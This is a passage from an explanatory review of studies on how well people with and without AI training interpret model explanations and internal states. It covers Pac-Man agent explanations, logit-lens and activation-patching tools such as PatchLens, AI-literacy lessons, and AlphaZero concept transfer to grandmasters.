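| Similar episode | A video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | +12.9 |
| Expected rewards | A description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | +4.6 |
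| Next action | A sentence giving the agent's next action | 28.7% | +1.7 |
| Saliency map | An image marking what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | -1.2 |

A result more than about two standard errors from chance is unlikely to be due to luck. By this measure, people learned something from the similar episodes and the expected rewards, but there is no good evidence that they learned anything from the other two.

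But the 400 answers were not independent, because each person gave four of them. Somebody who misunderstood the saliency maps probably did so every time. If each person's four answers were all right or all wrong, the study would contain only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 4.3 points. The true standard error lies between that and the figure for 400 independent answers. Even at 4.3 points, the score for similar episodes is 6.5 standard errors above chance, but the score for expected rewards is only 2.3 above it.

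The number of people who got at least three of their four answers right follows a similar pattern. If everyone guessed, it would be about 5 in 100. It was 44 with similar episodes, 9 with expected rewards, 8 with next actions, and 5 with saliency maps.

### How the average hides the goals

The 34.9 per cent for expected rewards comes mostly from one goal. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, and were close to chance on the other three. The overall figure makes it possible to calculate their average on those three:

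(4 × 34.9 - 50.5) / 3 = 29.7 per cent

People can score well above chance by using one superficial clue. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. A person who noticed this and understood nothing else would always get that goal right. For the other goals, they could rule out "lose a life" and guess among the remaining three, which would give them a score of 33 per cent. If people used the minus sign in this way for a third of their answers and guessed the rest, they would score 50 per cent on "lose a life", 28 per cent on each of the other goals and 33 per cent overall, which is very close to the actual results.

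The next-action sentences produced a similar pattern, with 46.5 per cent accuracy for "survive" and roughly chance for the rest. This is partly because people favoured "survive" as an answer. They chose it 144 times out of 400, or 36 per cent, so they would have been right about that agent fairly often even if the sentences had been uninformative. Towers and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to believe an agent would try to lose.

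With similar episodes, people identified every goal more often than chance, but accuracy varied. It was 69.3 per cent for eating pills and ghosts and 40.5 per cent for eating dots. People mistook the dots goal for the pills-and-ghosts goal slightly more often than they identified it correctly. An agent has to eat dots on its way to anything else, so short videos of the two goals may look much the same.

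When people used saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They most often took the dot-eating agent for one that ate pills and ghosts, the pills-and-ghosts agent for one trying to survive, and the surviving agent for one that ate pills and ghosts. The error was clearest for the agent trying to lose a life, which people identified as the dot-eating agent in 37 of about 100 answers. Towers and colleagues attribute these errors to a difference between the parts of the screen people think matter for a goal and the parts the network uses. If a map marks the dots near the agent, a person naturally concludes that the agent is trying to eat them, even if the network uses them for something else.

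This is plausible, but the pattern across all four goals is weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone guessed at random, the most popular answer would be wrong for any one goal about three-quarters of the time, and for all four goals about a third of the time. The 37 answers for "eat dots" are harder to attribute to chance, since guessing would produce about 25.

### Confidence and felt understanding

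Participants' confidence was a fair guide to their accuracy for only one type of explanation. In the table below, "confident" includes "very confident", and the final column shows participants' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Confident answers | Accuracy of confident answers | Accuracy of all answers | Felt understanding |
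|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar episode | 68% | 57% | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With similar episodes, accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. With next-action sentences, people felt confident more than half the time, but their confident answers were right about as often as guesses. They also rated these sentences almost as highly as the similar episodes, although accuracy was 24 points lower. A sentence such as "the agent moves left" is clear, and people may have mistaken that clarity for knowledge of why the agent moved. The chart of expected rewards had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy, so a developer who chose between the chart and the next-action sentences by rating would pick the sentences,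 from which people learned less.

The study has limits that Towers and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing. The study asked only four questions per explanation and did not check participants' attention after the introduction. The best participant got only 9 of the 16 answers right. The recruitment criteria did not exclude people who knew about AI. The most successful explanation was a video of the agent playing. This supports the view that people learn most from watching behaviour, but the study did not compare these videos with randomly chosen clips.

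None of this bears directly on recurrent memory. The agents were of a standard type that has no recurrent memory, and a person would not need to read such memory to identify an agent's goal.

### A test of reading memory itself

To test whether people can read an agent's memory, researchers need questions that nobody can answer reliably from the agent's behaviour. The invented Doom episode, in which the agent reaches a junction long after passing the blue sphere, could provide such questions. Researchers would look for junctions where the agent turns left, towards the sphere, if its memory contains the sighting, and right if it does not. The view at the junction would be the same in both cases.

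An agent that has seen the sphere will usually remember it, so ordinary episodes would let people answer correctly by watching. To prevent this, the researchers could exchange the memory states of two episodes just before the junction. The episodes would have to match in everything except the sighting, and the researchers would keep only the junctions where the exchange really changed the turn. This gives four kinds of case, in equal numbers:

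| What the video shows | Memory at the junction | Agent's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent passes the sphere | Contains the sighting | Left |
| Agent passes the sphere | Does not contain it | Right |
| Agent never sees the sphere | Contains a sighting from another episode | Left |
| Agent never sees the sphere | Does not contain one | Right |

The rule "it goes back for what it has seen" gives the right answer in the top and bottom rows but not in the middle two, so a person who relies on it will score 50 per cent. Someone who reads the memory correctly can get all four right.

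All participants would watch the episode up to the junction, and the researchers would tell them that the memory might not match what they had seen. One group would see only the video. A second would also see a readout of the memory. A third would see the video and a readout that only repeated events visible on the screen, to check whether an extra panel makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Everyone would practise on some episodes and see which way the agent turned, then predict its turn in new episodes without feedback. The readout must not include the agent's action probabilities, because people could then copy the answer, a weakness similar to that of the live chatbot chart.

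Before each prediction, the second group would also say whether the memory contained the sphere. The researchers arranged the exchange, so they know the answer and can distinguish people who misread the memory from people who read it correctly but did not know what the agent would do with it. A confidence rating and a one-sentence reason would help identify lucky guesses.

The test doesn't have to be large. With 60 people in each group and 20 junctions per person, each group would give 1,200 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error at 50 per cent accuracy would be 1.4 points. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, it would be about 2.5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 3.5 points. A ten-point advantage for people with the memory readout would be almost three standard errors. That advantage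 should come mainly from the middle two rows, where the video points to the wrong turn.

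## Whether the subject or the display defeats non-experts

Suppose that people predict the agent's turn at the Doom junction no better with a memory readout than without one. Internal states may be too hard for anyone without training to interpret, in which case specialists should do the reading. Or the readout may be badly designed, in which case a better one could help. The most direct evidence comes from Lincroft and colleagues, who built PatchLens, a website where people without AI training can examine and alter the internal states of large language models. These models are transformers, so the states are activations rather than a recurrent agent's memory.

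### Reading a state as words

A language model ends each run with a step that converts its last activation into a prediction. The step gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

scores = W × norm(h)

p(token i) = e^(score i) / sum over all tokens j of e^(score j)

Here h is the activation, "norm" rescales it to a standard size, and W is a table with one row of numbers for each token. In an invented example without the rescaling, h is (2, 1) and the rows for "Rome", "Paris" and "ham" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tokens' scores are then 3, 2 and 1, and their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

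The model normally does this only at its final layer. The logit lens applies the same step to the activations of an earlier layer ("logit" is the technical term for a score), giving the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) credits the technique to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who described it in 2020.

PatchLens shows the results in a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the highest-ranked token, and darker shading means a higher probability. When one large Llama model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third at layer 20 in the row for "Tower". The last cell of the last row shows the model's actual prediction, "Paris".

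The word "France" is easier for non-experts to read than the blue and orange cells in DRLViz, but it is only the closest match to the activation in the model's vocabulary. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model needs later may not appear among the top tokens. "France" is therefore a clue to what the activation contains, but it doesn't establish what the model will write or whether the model uses the information.

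### Copying a state from one run into another

The second technique, activation patching, tests whether the model uses a state. It takes three runs:

1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and save the activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the activation for the end of "Colosseum" with the saved activation for "Tower". Let the later layers continue as usual.

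On the third run, the model predicts "Paris". In PatchLens, a user makes the change by dragging the "Tower" cell onto the "um" cell in the other grid, "um" being one of the four tokens into which the model splits "Colosseum". A third grid then appears, with colours marking the cells that changed.

Copying the activation was enough to change the answer in this sentence, but that doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same place matters for another pair of prompts. Researchers usually repeat the test over many layers, positions and prompts before they draw such conclusions. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information may be somewhere else, or the two prompts may be a poor match. Lincroft and colleagues note that a learner can't tell an unchanged answer like this from a broken tool.

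They also write that a successful patch shows the learner that the output depended on the tokens the learner had read in the cell. This claim is too strong, because the patch copies the whole activation, including whatever the logit lens does not display. In this example the top word in the copied cell is "France", but the answer becomes "Paris". A further test would be to copy a cell whose top word is also "France" from a sentence about a landmark in Marseille. If the answer became "Marseille", it would have depended on information in the activation that the label "France" does not show.

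### What philosophy students made of it

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine-learning research. The students applied the logit lens to a smaller Llama model in a notebook, a document that combines text with runnable code, and saw the results as a heat map.

Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found potentially interesting behaviour with their own prompts. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

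To notice this, the student only had to know what a stereotype might look like and recognise it in a list of words, which took no knowledge of neural networks. But the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general. An obvious next step would be to try other professions and reverse the order of each pair. Another participant did generate many variants of a prompt, and ended up with more graphs than they could look at. Neither better labels nor a lecture on transformers would have solved these problems, because the students lacked practice in designing experiments. Lincroft and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

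The display caused difficulties too. Ten of the 13 students said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heat maps, and participants struggled to relate the rows and columns to what happens inside the model.

Some of the difficulty came from the subject itself. A transformer predicts a next token at every position in its input, not just at the end. This confused people who knew only a chatbot's finished replies, and an unplanned discussion of it took up much of the session. A good display can show that this happens, but someone still has to explain it.

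Lincroft and colleagues then tested the first complete version of PatchLens on ten philosophy students from a later year of the same summer school. The students had a short introduction and two hours with the tool. Nine completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average score was 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68, and individual scores ranged from 32.5 to 75.

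The students could not navigate the tool without outside help. Several had forgotten the difference between reading and patching, and someone who mistakes reading for patching will assume that the model uses every word in the grid. Two lost confidence in the tool when a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. The developers fixed the problem with spaces and added a walkthrough and more explanations. Two students found the grid crowded, but the developers kept it because it shows how a prediction develops across layers.

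### The comparison with 61 non-experts

In the main study, Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a website that teaches how a transformer is built. The website runs GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, and animates the flow of data from the input text to the next token. The researchers recruited adults online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned each to one tool. After exclusions, 61 participants remained, 32 with PatchLens and 29 with Transformer Explainer. After using the tool, they answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models generate text.

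The PatchLens group answered 7.44 questions correctly on average and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66, a difference of -1.22 (95 per cent interval -2.78 to 0.34). The data are compatible with anything from a Transformer Explainer lead of almost three questions to a PatchLens lead of about a third of a question, including no difference. The study was too small to settle the matter because it could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more.

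The estimate also depends on decisions about what to count:

| Version of the analysis | Difference in questions correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 questions, 61 people | -1.22 | -2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without the question about "weights" | -0.91 | -2.36 to 0.54 |
| With six excluded people restored | -0.54 | -2.08 to 0.99 |
| Adjusted for two differences between the groups | -1.28 | -3.07 to 0.51 |

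For the question in the second row, three of the four answer options, including the correct one, mention the model's weights (the settings that training adjusts). Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights", but the guided lessons in PatchLens do not, so PatchLens users may have understood the idea without recognising the word. The researchers had excluded most of the six people in the third row for changing their answers to the screening questions until they qualified. The last adjustment was needed because the groups differed slightly despite random assignment. For example, people in the Transformer Explainer group started out more interested in AI.

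PatchLens users answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67 per cent, both well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But they may have known many of the answers already, since 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week. Nobody took the test before using a tool, and there was no comparison group without a tool.

A larger study with the same questions would still not show whether people can read an internal state, because none of the 13 questions presents one. In one question, participants choose the best description of how a chatbot writes a four-sentence answer. The correct choice is that the model produces one token at a time and runs again after each, with everything so far as input. Someone could learn this from a single paragraph and still have no idea what "France" at layer 20 means. Another person might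 read the grid well without knowing why models limit the length of their input, which another question covers.

A test of reading would need a grid the participants had not seen. They could predict how a patch would change the model's answer, and the researchers could run the patch to check the prediction. Participants could also interpret a failed patch. Suppose copying the "Tower" cell at a much later layer leaves the answer at "Rome". Participants would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the Eiffel Tower or that the cell contains nothing about Paris. The result shows only that this copy, at this layer and position, did not change the answer.

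Participants' ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide to how much they understood. The PatchLens group rated its ability to explain the material slightly higher than the other group (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5), although it had answered fewer questions correctly.

### What participants did and what they found hard

The groups differed more clearly in how they used the tools. Among PatchLens users, 21 of 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users. This is partly because the tools are designed differently. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its lessons suggests a prompt for users to write themselves, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place.

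Many PatchLens prompts kept the form of a lesson but changed its content. One lesson uses a sentence about a favourite colour to show that the model has access only to the prompt. A participant then tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". This is a sensible experiment with a clear prediction, and it suggests people can design simple tests once they have a pattern to follow. The study did not measure whether participants drew the right conclusions.

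PatchLens users also reported less mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8 for the other group. In random pairs of one user from each group, the PatchLens user would give the lower rating more often than the higher one, by 38 percentage points (95 per cent interval 12 to 61). But both medians are high, and both tools scored below the usability benchmark.

Lincroft and colleagues argue that PatchLens users had trouble with the interface, while Transformer Explainer users had trouble with the material. They base this on written comments, which they sorted into categories. The table gives the share of people who mentioned each difficulty.

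| Difficulty | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or using the controls | 34% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar terms or assumed knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Saying outright that they were confused | 6% | 34% |
| Understanding what rows, layers, cells or values mean | 38% | 24% |

The first three rows fit the argument, but the last, which was the most common complaint about PatchLens, fits less well. Working out what a cell means is a large part of reading an internal state. A person who cannot do it may be confused by the grid's layout or may not understand that a model makes provisional predictions before its final one, and the comments do not distinguish between the two.

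The low figure for unfamiliar terms is also less impressive than it looks, because people are unlikely to complain about concepts they never had to learn. PatchLens teaches few technical terms beyond "token" and "next-token prediction", while Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and more.

The percentages are rough. Most comments were about a sentence long, and the two researchers who sorted them independently had an agreement score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect, before they discussed their differences. The comments also cover only the problems that people noticed. Someone who assumed that the model was about to write "France" would have had no reason to mention that assumption.

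### The same material in different displays

PatchLens and Transformer Explainer teach different material and display it differently, so comparing them can't show whether the subject or the display defeats non-experts. A better comparison would keep the material the same. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) came close to this when they evaluated their own tool. They randomly assigned 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI to use the tool's website, read a popular blog post or watch a popular series of videos. They removed irrelevant parts of the post and the videos so that all three covered the same six topics. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then answered seven questions from memory.

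People who used the website got 73.3 per cent of the questions right, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = .021 for both comparisons). The video group scored lower than the website group but rated its own understanding about as highly. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can give viewers an illusion of understanding.

This is the best evidence that presentation matters, at least for learning how a transformer works. The website worked best on topics where people could change something and see the result, such as the settings that make a model's output more or less random. Scores were lower for the one topic without its own interactive elements. But the sample was more capable and attentive than the general public. About 30 per cent of participants had a background in computer science or information technology, and the researchers excluded 38 of the original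 128 for failing simple checks or showing little engagement. As in the PatchLens study, participants answered questions about general concepts and did not have to interpret a particular activation.

The results of a larger experiment, however, could mean that the subject is the problem. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 605 people one of four topics and gave them an interactive tutorial, a static version of it or no tutorial. Scores generally rose on fairness, diversity and the way datasets represent the world, but fell on language models in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues reply that the display may have been at fault.

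Neither explanation accounts for the drop in scores in the group that had no tutorial, although that drop could be due to chance (p = .11). A simpler possibility is that the second test was harder, which would lower the scores of all three groups. The questions before the tutorial were about a model that summarises scientific papers, and those afterwards were about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a court document.

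The questions were also about risks and sensible precautions, such as having a lawyer verify the cases a model cites. People can answer these without knowing anything about a model's internal states, so the fall in scores is not good evidence that those states are too hard to understand. The results are another reason to be cautious about self-ratings, because the interactive group's average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 while their test scores fell.

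Other short lessons on language models have gone better. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had 162 students in an introductory computing course train a small language model in their own browsers. Before and after the training, the students explained why such models sometimes produce strange or incorrect text. In their later explanations, they attributed fewer human qualities to the model and referred more to its data and how it works. Computing students are not typical lay people, but the result weakens the argument that the subject is too hard for a brief lesson.

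Researchers could separate the two causes by varying both the display and the teaching while using the same set of activations. Some participants would see a conventional heat map and others the PatchLens grid. Half of each group would first learn what layers and positions are, and everyone would then predict the effects of patches they had not seen. The display would have been an obstacle if the grid raised scores even without the lesson, whereas the subject would have been the obstacle if only the lesson helped. In a related proposal, Lincroft and colleagues suggest teaching people how a transformer is built before they start altering its states.

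Even a clear success for the grid might not carry over to the Doom agent. Someone would have to come up with labels for the agent's memory, and a wrong label could mislead people however well it was displayed.

### Whether such lessons change how people use chatbots

Studies of short lessons disagree about whether learning how a language model works changes the way people use chatbots. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 secondary-school students in Estonia a text about ChatGPT. One group's version, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The students then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted wrong suggestions slightly less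 often than the others (48.7 against 55.9 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected correct suggestions significantly more often (36.8 against 19.1 per cent). They seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, had better results with a two-hour workshop in which pupils also practised writing prompts and judging answers. Two days later, 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 solved science problems with a chatbot. When a suggested prompt left out important information, pupils who had attended the workshop accepted it less often than those who had not (51.5 against 66.7 per cent). When they accepted it, they asked follow-up questions more often (59.2 against 27.9 per cent). The workshop group's final answers also scored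 modestly higher, at 11.38 out of 20 compared with 10.29. The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*) ran a randomised trial with Australian adults who had not been to university. They found that a short animation or set of images made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions. The trial measured people's intentions, not their behaviour.

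The contrast between the two school studies may be due to the hours of practice, but the tasks and age groups also differed. Neither lesson involved looking at a model's internal states. Lincroft and colleagues tested participants immediately after a single session, so it is still unknown whether someone who has watched "Rome" turn into "Paris" will check a chatbot's next answer more carefully.

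## How expert and non-expert readings differ

After a two-hour session with PatchLens, a person still has far less expertise than someone who builds such models for a living. It is less clear how the expert's extra years of training affect a reading, because AI experts differ from other people in several ways at once. Element 17, the invented memory element that might record either seeing or collecting the red armour, can illustrate four of these differences.

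| What a reader may lack | How this could spoil a reading of element 17 |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | They cannot follow the display because they don't know what "element" or "activation" means. |
| Knowledge of the architecture | They assume that the agent must use the element because its value changes when armour appears. |
| Knowledge of the task | They don't realise that the agent will often meet the red armour too early, so they never think of the episode that would settle the matter. |
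| The habit of testing a reading on new cases | They find one episode that fits "has seen it" and stop there. |

A non-expert could learn the vocabulary from a glossary in minutes and the architecture from a short course. An experienced Doom player already knows the task. The habit of testing takes practice, but people can acquire it in many fields besides AI.

### Unlabelled numbers and plain sentences

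The most direct comparison of people with and without AI training is *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), a study of explainable AI (XAI) using robots that "think out loud". Its participants were 96 undergraduates from an AI course, who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, and 83 people recruited online who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

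Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in the text beside them. One robot gave reasons for its moves in everyday language, and another only announced them ("I will move right"). The third displayed its Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each possible action, with no labels to show what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. The agent had no recurrent memory, but its Q-values, like a memory state, are unlabelled numbers from inside the agent.

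Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including understandability and intelligence, and explained their rankings. Overall, both groups favoured the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. People without AI training had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its moves. The students had about twice the other group's odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot with the numbers.

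The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they judged the robot that displayed them to be more intelligent. Many assumed that an algorithm produced the numbers and that they could use them to debug the robot if it failed. The other group mostly preferred the announcements because they could check whether the robot did what it announced. But some of them were also impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. AI training therefore did not prevent misplaced faith in numbers, and may have encouraged it.

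Training helped a small minority of students work out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the action with the highest number. Even fewer guessed that the numbers were estimates of reward. Working out how the robot chose actions may not have required a course. Suppose the display reads 3.1, 2.7, 4.0, 1.2 and 0.5, and the robot moves right. If the order of the actions stays the same, anyone who compares the position of the highest number with the robot's next move could discover the rule after a few steps. They still wouldn't know why the estimated reward for moving right is so high.

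Participants gave rankings rather than answers that could be right or wrong, so the study cannot show which group understood the robots better. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as their familiarity with technology.

### AI-written explanations of a model's internals

If the difficulty lies mainly in unfamiliar terms and displays, an explanation in plain words should help. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested this idea with a website that has three pages about the internals of OLMo-2, a fairly small language model:

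- A heat map shows how much each token of the prompt influenced each token of the answer.
- A three-dimensional plot compares the prompt's activation with average activations for known types of task, such as naming capitals or translating into German.
- A diagram traces the path from prompt to answer through intermediate features with labels such as "country-related terms".

A second AI model receives an image of each display together with its main figures, and writes an explanation. The study's 18 participants were all computer science undergraduates, mostly novice or intermediate users of language models. They spent about an hour with the site and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. The most experienced group got every question right, intermediates averaged 98 per cent and novices 95 per cent. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not significant (p = .23).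 Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels.

The results don't establish that non-experts can read the displays as well as experts. On average, novices missed less than half a question out of nine, so the test was too easy to reveal much of a gap. With only 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with anything from about -0.2 to 0.7. No group used the displays without the written explanations, and participants often relied on the facilitator for context. A computer science student who is new to language models is also much better prepared than most of the public.

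AI-written explanations can contain mistakes, so ELIA checks them. The model that wrote an explanation first lists every checkable claim in it. A program compares claims about numbers with the data behind the display. For more abstract claims, the same model assesses whether they are plausible, under fixed rules meant to stop it from approving its own errors. The website displays the verdict on each claim.

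| Page | Claims that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of each token | 181 of 204 | 89% |
| Comparison with known tasks | 150 of 155 | 97% |
| Path through features | 297 of 308 | 96% |

About one in nine claims about token influence failed verification, and some of those that passed were also doubtful. According to one explanation, a link between the full stop in the prompt and the word "It" in the answer suggested that the model had recognised the need to start a new sentence. The system marked this as verified because the tokens' influence scores were above a threshold. Those scores are evidence of a link, but not of what the model recognised. Someone who knows what an influence score measures could object, while a novice might trust the word "verified". The comprehension scores don't show whether any participant noticed such problems.

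### Misreadings by lay people and by data scientists

People sometimes misread displays that require no technical vocabulary. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 online workers short reviews in which a stronger red behind a word meant that the word was more important to a model. For each of 150 sentences, participants rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the colours at random, so participants could not infer importance from the words themselves.

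Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but the words themselves also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise was perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Participants also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that they confused how much a word affected the model with how important it would be to them. One participant rated a full stop only 3 despite its red background, because they could not see why it would be important.

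Word length also affected the ratings of 25 German speakers and of 60 people who saw colours calculated from a real model. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured backgrounds with bar charts, the effect of word length disappeared. They did not test experts, so their results don't show that training in AI protects against these errors.

Similar errors could easily occur with the memory grid in DRLViz. An element that keeps its value for 200 steps forms a long coloured bar, which may look more important than an element that changes for only three steps, even if the short change decides a turn. Someone who thinks a sensible player would remember the armour may also be too quick to label an element "armour".

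Data scientists can be just as willing to accept what a chart seems to show. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant used one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction. The researchers had planted six common problems in the exercise. For example, they had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions spike at that age.

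On average, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem counted as finding it. Four of the 11 questioned the spike at age 38. Another noticed it, could not explain it, and decided that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it. Only one person spotted that three job categories were different names for federal employees. Yet participants' average confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

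Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged to make the least important features appear the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less likely to consider the model ready for use. Few participants in either group could accurately describe what the charts showed. More experienced data scientists still sometimes accepted the nonsensical charts, but they did so less often, so practice seems to help.

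Interpretability tools may discourage checking. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested 119 machine-learning practitioners and found that those with such tools spent a fifth as long on the task and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model than those without them. The researchers explain this by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

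These studies tested charts of data and predictions rather than memory states, but they are still good evidence that experts do not always check their readings. The DRLViz expert who corrected his label did so by following one element through several episodes, which the tool did not require.

### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero's concepts

People who know a task very well may be able to learn from a network's internal states without learning how the network works. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts still correspond closely to the program's internal representations. A strong player therefore already has words for some of what the network represents.

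Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that players did not already have. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and prefers one of them. The researchers compared the activations along a preferred continuation with those along a worse one, and searched for a list of numbers v that satisfied this condition at every step t:

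v · z_t(preferred) ≥ v · z_t(worse)

Here z_t is the activation at step t. If v represents a concept such as "room for the pieces to move", the preferred continuation has at least as much of it as the alternative at every step. The researchers reversed the condition for plans that avoid something. They favoured a v with few non-zero numbers, to keep each concept simple.

The researchers then discarded most of the candidates. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned it but could learn it from examples, and if it fit the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions in which it guided AlphaZero's choice of move.

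Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
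| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice worthwhile. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained its advantages in ordinary chess terms. On new puzzles for the same concept, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in two of four cases, up from none of four before.

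Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. Even at 0.32, the average gain would be more than twice the standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

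It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned, because no comparison group studied other AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the exercise may have prompted the players to look for more surprising moves in general. But the scores may also understate what the players learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another.

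The grandmasters worked only with chess positions and moves, after AI specialists had extracted the concepts. They saw no activations and were given no names for the concepts. The study therefore supports the idea that knowledge of a task can replace vocabulary and knowledge of the architecture when specialists present an internal state through examples. It doesn't show that players can read the state themselves. World champions are also exceptionally good at finding patterns in chess positions, and a club player might learn nothing from four puzzles.

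The same approach could work for the Doom agent. Specialists could collect clips in which element 17 is positive and clips in which it is negative, and ask experienced players what distinguishes the two sets. The players could then test their answer by sorting new clips, without looking at the grid.

### What AI training seems to add

Vocabulary is probably the easiest difference between expert and non-expert readers to address, but there is only weak evidence that plainer wording makes non-experts more accurate. In one study, people without AI training preferred plain announcements to unlabelled numbers, and in the ELIA study, novices did well with written explanations. Neither study compared the same readers' accuracy with and without plain wording.

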